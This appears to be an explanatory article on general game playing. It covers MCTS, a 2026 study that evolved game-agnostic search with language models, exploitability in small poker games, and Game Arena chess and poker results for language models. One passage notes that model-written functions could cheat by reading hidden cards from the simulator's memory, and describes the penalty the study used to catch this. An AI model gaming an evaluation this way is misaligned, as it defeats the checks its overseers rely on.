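Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford University started a competition for general game players in 2005. The organizers wrote the rules of each game in a formal logic language and sent them to the competing programs. Each program had a fixed time to study the rules and a fixed time for each move. Entrants did not know the games in advance, so they could not build in opening moves or a hand-tuned evaluation function.

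CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won the general game playing competition in 2007 and 2008 with MCTS. Random playouts suit this task because they need only the legal moves and the final result, both of which the rules supply. In most games they are a poor guide to who is winning, but a program that has just received the rules has few other ways to judge a position. The competition's original language for writing rules could describe only games without chance or hidden information. Michael Thielscher published an extension in 2010 that added both.

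AlphaZero replaced random playouts with a trained network, but training one takes far longer than a competition allows. A language model can instead read the rules and write an evaluation function as ordinary code. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach in a 2026 study and also used language models to improve the search algorithm.

### Separating the search from the knowledge

Their agent has a game-specific part and a general part, which they call the mechanism. The mechanism is the same code in every game. It chooses which moves to follow down the tree, updates the averages, divides the simulations among the moves in the current position, picks the final move, and keeps parallel threads from all exploring the same line.

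The game-specific part consists of three functions:

- One gives each legal move a prior probability.
- One estimates the result from a given position. In Hex, for example, an evolved version counts how many more stones a player needs to connect their two sides.
- One guesses the hidden information, and does nothing in games like chess.

The language models could rewrite any of these functions, but the overall procedure was fixed. It follows information-set MCTS.

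Li and colleagues ran the process on AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model, here Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposes changes to a program and automatic tests determine which versions are kept. The training set was 50 games from OpenSpiel, an open-source collection of games for research, including chess, Go on two board sizes, Leduc poker, dark chess and Scotland Yard. A separate process improved each game's functions, while a single process improved the mechanism for all 50. Improving everything together would have let the mechanism adapt to the quirks of individual games.

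In games with hidden information, a model-written function can most easily guess the opponent's cards by reading them from the simulator's memory. The system therefore tested every candidate function in 20 trial games, drawing ten guesses at each decision. Every guess had to match the player's observations and legal moves exactly, and the system gave candidates that failed a large penalty.

Each run tested about 6,400 programs and cost roughly $5,400 in model fees at list prices. There were five independent runs.

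### How the system scored a mechanism

A mediocre search can look strong if it has a good evaluation function. To separate the two, the system ran each new mechanism and a standard PUCT search with the same game-specific functions against the same opponents. The main score, amplification, is

(F − F_PUCT) / (U_max − F_PUCT)

where F is the new mechanism's average result, F_PUCT is PUCT's and U_max is the best possible result. Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1. If PUCT averages 0.2 and the new mechanism averages 0.6, the amplification is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, meaning that the new mechanism closes half the gap between PUCT and a perfect score. Dividing by the gap puts games with very different scoring on one scale.

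A second score uses the same comparison, but the game-specific functions play without search. If they average −0.2 in the example, this score is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. For each score, the system averaged over the middle half of the games so that a few extreme results could not dominate. It switched randomly between the two scores when choosing which mechanism to modify next.

The opponents also improved. They began as standard OpenSpiel programs. When the agents for a game stopped improving or won almost every game, the best one became the new opponent if it won at least 60% of a fresh set of games against the old one.

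### What evolved

The most consistent of the five resulting searches, BIFV-MCTS, is a modified PUCT. It has four main changes:

1. The exploration bonus grows slightly with the number of legal moves. It is 15% larger with 20 moves and 28% larger with 250.
2. The bonus is another 25% larger in games with hidden information.
3. An unvisited move starts with a pessimistic value that depends on its prior. On a scale from 0 to 1, when a position has 100 visits, an unvisited move with a prior of 80% starts at 0.37 and one with a prior of 20% starts at 0.23.
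4. When two moves have equal visits at the end, the one with the higher average value wins the tie.

The other runs produced different formulas. Li and colleagues tested BIFV-MCTS with each of its four changes removed in turn. Every removal hurt performance when neural networks supplied the priors and values, but the effects in other games were mixed. No single change accounts for the gains.

Only the second change is aimed at hidden information, and it merely makes the search explore more. Unlike ReBeL and Student of Games, the mechanism does not compute how a player would act if they held different hidden cards.

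### Results against other searches

The study compared each evolved mechanism with 15 established forms of MCTS, including PUCT, after tuning their settings on the training games. All 16 searches used the same game-specific functions and had 50 milliseconds per move.

Within each game, Li and colleagues ranked the searches with AlphaRank, which models a population of players who all use one search until someone tries another that does better, and then everyone switches. The more time the population spends on a search in the long run, the higher that search ranks. Searches that beat one another in a cycle share the population's time, whereas Elo would force them into an order.

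The percentages in the table are the share of games in which the evolved search ranked above the other search, not the share of matches won. A narrow lead in a game counts as much as a large one. An even result would be 50%.

| Test games | Number of games | Ranked above PUCT | Ranked above the toughest of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65% | 59% |
| Held-out games | 19 | 62% | 52% |
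| Synthesized games | 360 | 70% | 57% |
| Games with neural networks | 17 | 53% | 53% |

The evolved searches did almost as well on held-out games as on the 50 training games, so they had not simply adapted to the training set. The held-out set included Amazons, Skat, Hanabi and Phantom Go. It had only 19 games, so 62% of it is about 12 games. One of the 19, Dark Hex, also appeared in the training set with slightly different rules.

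The result on the synthesized games rests on the most evidence, but PUCT was a weak opponent there and ranked below plain MCTS without priors overall. The evolved search scored 57% against the best established method, which adjusts its own settings during play, and that is still a clear lead over 360 games.

The games are traditional, and only their simulators are synthesized. Li and colleagues collected rules from Wikipedia for games such as Achi, a Ghanaian alignment game, and had a language model turn each description into a working program. Of the 360 games, 166 have hidden information and 194 do not. To check the method, they generated simulators for 38 games that already had reliable ones and compared the two versions over thousands of random games. All 38 passed. Gemini's training data may well have included the Wikipedia articles, but this should not affect the comparison between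 the 16 searches much, since they all used the same model-written functions.

The test with neural networks is closest to AlphaZero's design. In 17 games, networks trained by self-play supplied the priors and values, and the evolved mechanism performed about as well as PUCT. The margin of error was eight percentage points, so either could have a modest advantage. The mechanism's gains in other tests may therefore depend on handwritten or model-written evaluations.

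Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 1,000 simulations per move instead of a time limit. BIFV-MCTS stayed first in all four groups of games. The mechanism from another run dropped to seventh of 16 on the held-out games, so the process does not always produce an equally good search.

Preparing for a new game was automatic. A language model wrote five versions of the game-specific functions, and a small tournament between them selected the best. This is much lighter than AlphaZero's training. The 50-millisecond limit does not include this preparation, so the comparison measures the quality of the search, not how quickly an agent can get ready.

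### Guessing the opponent's cards

In the hidden-information games, ranking well against other forms of MCTS is weak evidence that a search is close to equilibrium. Li and colleagues therefore computed exact exploitability, which the system had not optimized during evolution, in three small games. At each information state, they ran the search 20 times and averaged the results into a fixed policy. This policy fairly represents how the program plays, because the program clears its tree before every move and no search depends on an earlier one.

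The table shows exploitability, in each game's own units, with 1,000 simulations per search. Lower is better.

| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| PUCT with random playouts | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Evolved mechanism with random playouts | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| Evolved mechanism, priors and values | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
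| The same, plus evolved guesses about hidden information | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| 100 iterations of CFR | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

In Leduc poker, the mechanism alone was less exploitable with 100 simulations than PUCT with 1,000. In Liar's Dice, its advantage disappeared at 1,000 simulations.

Adding the evolved guesses probably made play slightly easier to exploit in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. The Leduc figure of 1.207 has a standard error of 0.17, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. Averaged over every setting in the study, the guesses raised exploitability by 0.059 in Leduc poker and 0.021 in Liar's Dice, each about three times its standard error, and lowered it by 0.008 in Kuhn poker.

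This happens because the evolved functions infer hidden cards from the opponent's moves using fixed assumptions. For example, a function might assume that a player who raises usually has a good card. This helps against the ordinary opponents used in training, but an opponent who knows the assumption can raise with the worst card, and the search will fold too often.

Ignoring the opponent's moves is not safe either, as the coin game that illustrates non-locality shows. A method has to work out both players' policies together. CFR does this, and after 100 iterations its exploitability is 9 to 21 times lower than that of the best evolved search in each game. But CFR has to go through the whole game, which is practical here only because the games are tiny.

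More simulations would probably not close the gap. Li and colleagues point out that MCTS visits concentrate on a single move as the search grows, which an opponent can exploit in a game that requires a mixed strategy.

### Against specialist programs

The evolved searches lost heavily to dedicated engines in most of the ten games where they were compared. In 9 by 9 Go, KataGo, a leading open-source program, used only its neural network, without looking ahead, and still won about 90% of games against an evolved search running 1,600 simulations per move. In 13 by 13 Hex, the evolved search won no games against the specialist program KataHex at any setting. In shogi, its best score against the engine YaneuraOu was 0.1%.

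Search made the evolved agent stronger. In 9 by 9 Go, the agent with 1,600 simulations won about 94% of its games against its own heuristics playing without search. But those heuristics were much worse than KataGo's network. The small networks that Li and colleagues trained were even weaker, and lost to the model-written heuristics in most games.

In the card game Hearts, search gave no systematic improvement. With most simulation budgets, the agent scored slightly under 50% against its own heuristics playing without search. In bridge, search did better than the heuristics alone, but in some runs the agent bid too high and lost heavily to the specialist program WBridge5.

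An agent that prepares quickly for any game is therefore useful mainly where no specialist exists, as with most of the 360 traditional games. Learning to play a game well still takes training, and hidden-information games also require a different kind of search.

### Language models that search

Li and colleagues use language models to produce ordinary code for their agent beforehand, and no language model runs while the agent plays. Other systems use a language model during the game.

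*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trained a language model on board games and compared two ways of making it plan. In external search, a separate program builds a tree with MCTS and calls the model to suggest moves, predict the next position and estimate who is winning. The model does the job of AlphaZero's network and, like MuZero's learned model, also replaces the rules. In internal search, the model does the search itself by writing out continuations and their values as text before it chooses a move.

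General-purpose language models were unreliable at chess and even at tic-tac-toe when the paper appeared, partly because they lost track of the board. The trained model kept track of positions throughout a game and made legal moves. With search, it reached grandmaster strength in chess. It had trained specifically on chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. All four games have perfect information, so the results provide no evidence about planning when information is hidden.

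What a language model's game results show depends on what does the searching. A model that writes a search program deserves credit for the design, but much of the program's strength comes from the computer's speed. A model that can call Stockfish will play superb chess, and its results will mostly measure Stockfish. A test of how well the model itself plays has to forbid tools and make the model choose each move.

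### Public contests in chess and poker

Google and the data-science platform Kaggle set up Game Arena for tests of this kind. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced it in August 2025, along with a knockout chess exhibition between eight models. A larger tournament, in which every model would play every other, was to follow. According to Chessdom, OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition, which also included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. The models received only text and had no tools. Because a knockout has few games, the all-play-all results are better evidence of strength.

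*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports full results for models current in February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour. On every turn, the model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it answered with an illegal move, it could try again up to three times, and after a fourth failure it lost the game.

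In heads-up no-limit hold'em, each pair played 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt every set of cards twice, swapping the players' seats and cards the second time. Hands came in blocks of 100, and within a block the model could read the full record of earlier hands, including the opponent's private cards, which are normally secret unless the players compare hands. The models' instructions were to play close to equilibrium by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits.

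The table covers nine models with published results in both games. The chess ratings are on Game Arena's own scale, where the weakest model is rated zero. The poker column gives average winnings per hand against all opponents.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,325 | −152 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,297 | +55 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +466 |
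| Grok 4 | 773 | +271 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −192 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −949 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +128 |

The models' chess and poker rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker. The two Claude models made money at poker despite being far behind in chess. Among these models, skill at one kind of game evidently did not carry over to the other.

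In chess, the Elo formula predicts that Gemini 3 Pro should score about 86% against o3 and 91% against GPT-5.2. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues evaluated the positions with Stockfish and found that the models were roughly equal in the opening, with differences emerging in the middle of the game. Weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as games went on. When the models could choose their own openings, they nearly always played the Sicilian Defence, so the organizers ran a second tournament from 20 common openings. The ranking was similar, which suggests that memorized openings do not explain the differences.

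Kelly, who manages the project at Google DeepMind, says the models rely on pattern recognition to narrow down the moves, while Stockfish examines millions of positions per second. A model reasoning in text can examine very few positions, and a missed reply in a sharp middlegame often decides the game.

The poker figures need more care because large wins against weak opponents can raise a model's overall score. GPT-5.2 was clearly the best and had the advantage against every opponent. But its margin of 466 mbb/h is an average over a field that included GPT-5 mini, which lost 949 mbb/h, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it won so much from the weakest ones that its total was third-best.

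Head-to-head results did not match the overall ranking either. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but won 65% of its 100-hand matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro played cautiously, folding 44% of the time when it was in the big blind and the opponent raised, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Folding that often lets an opponent profit by raising with almost any hand, which is a plausible reason for Gemini 3 Pro's losses.

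None of this measures exploitability. Revealing the cards after each hand rewards a model for learning its opponent's habits, which is useful but different from playing a policy that no opponent can beat. A model that beats other language models may still be far from equilibrium.

Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, first among 265 on a separate chess leaderboard in April 2026, with a rating of 1,869. That rating is not comparable with Game Arena's ratings because each leaderboard uses its own scale.

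The same language model can play both chess and poker, but this does not show whether it can play a game from its rules alone, because its training data contains much of the extensive writing and many of the game records on both. A better test would have models play newly invented games without tools, and measure exploitability where the game is small enough to calculate it.
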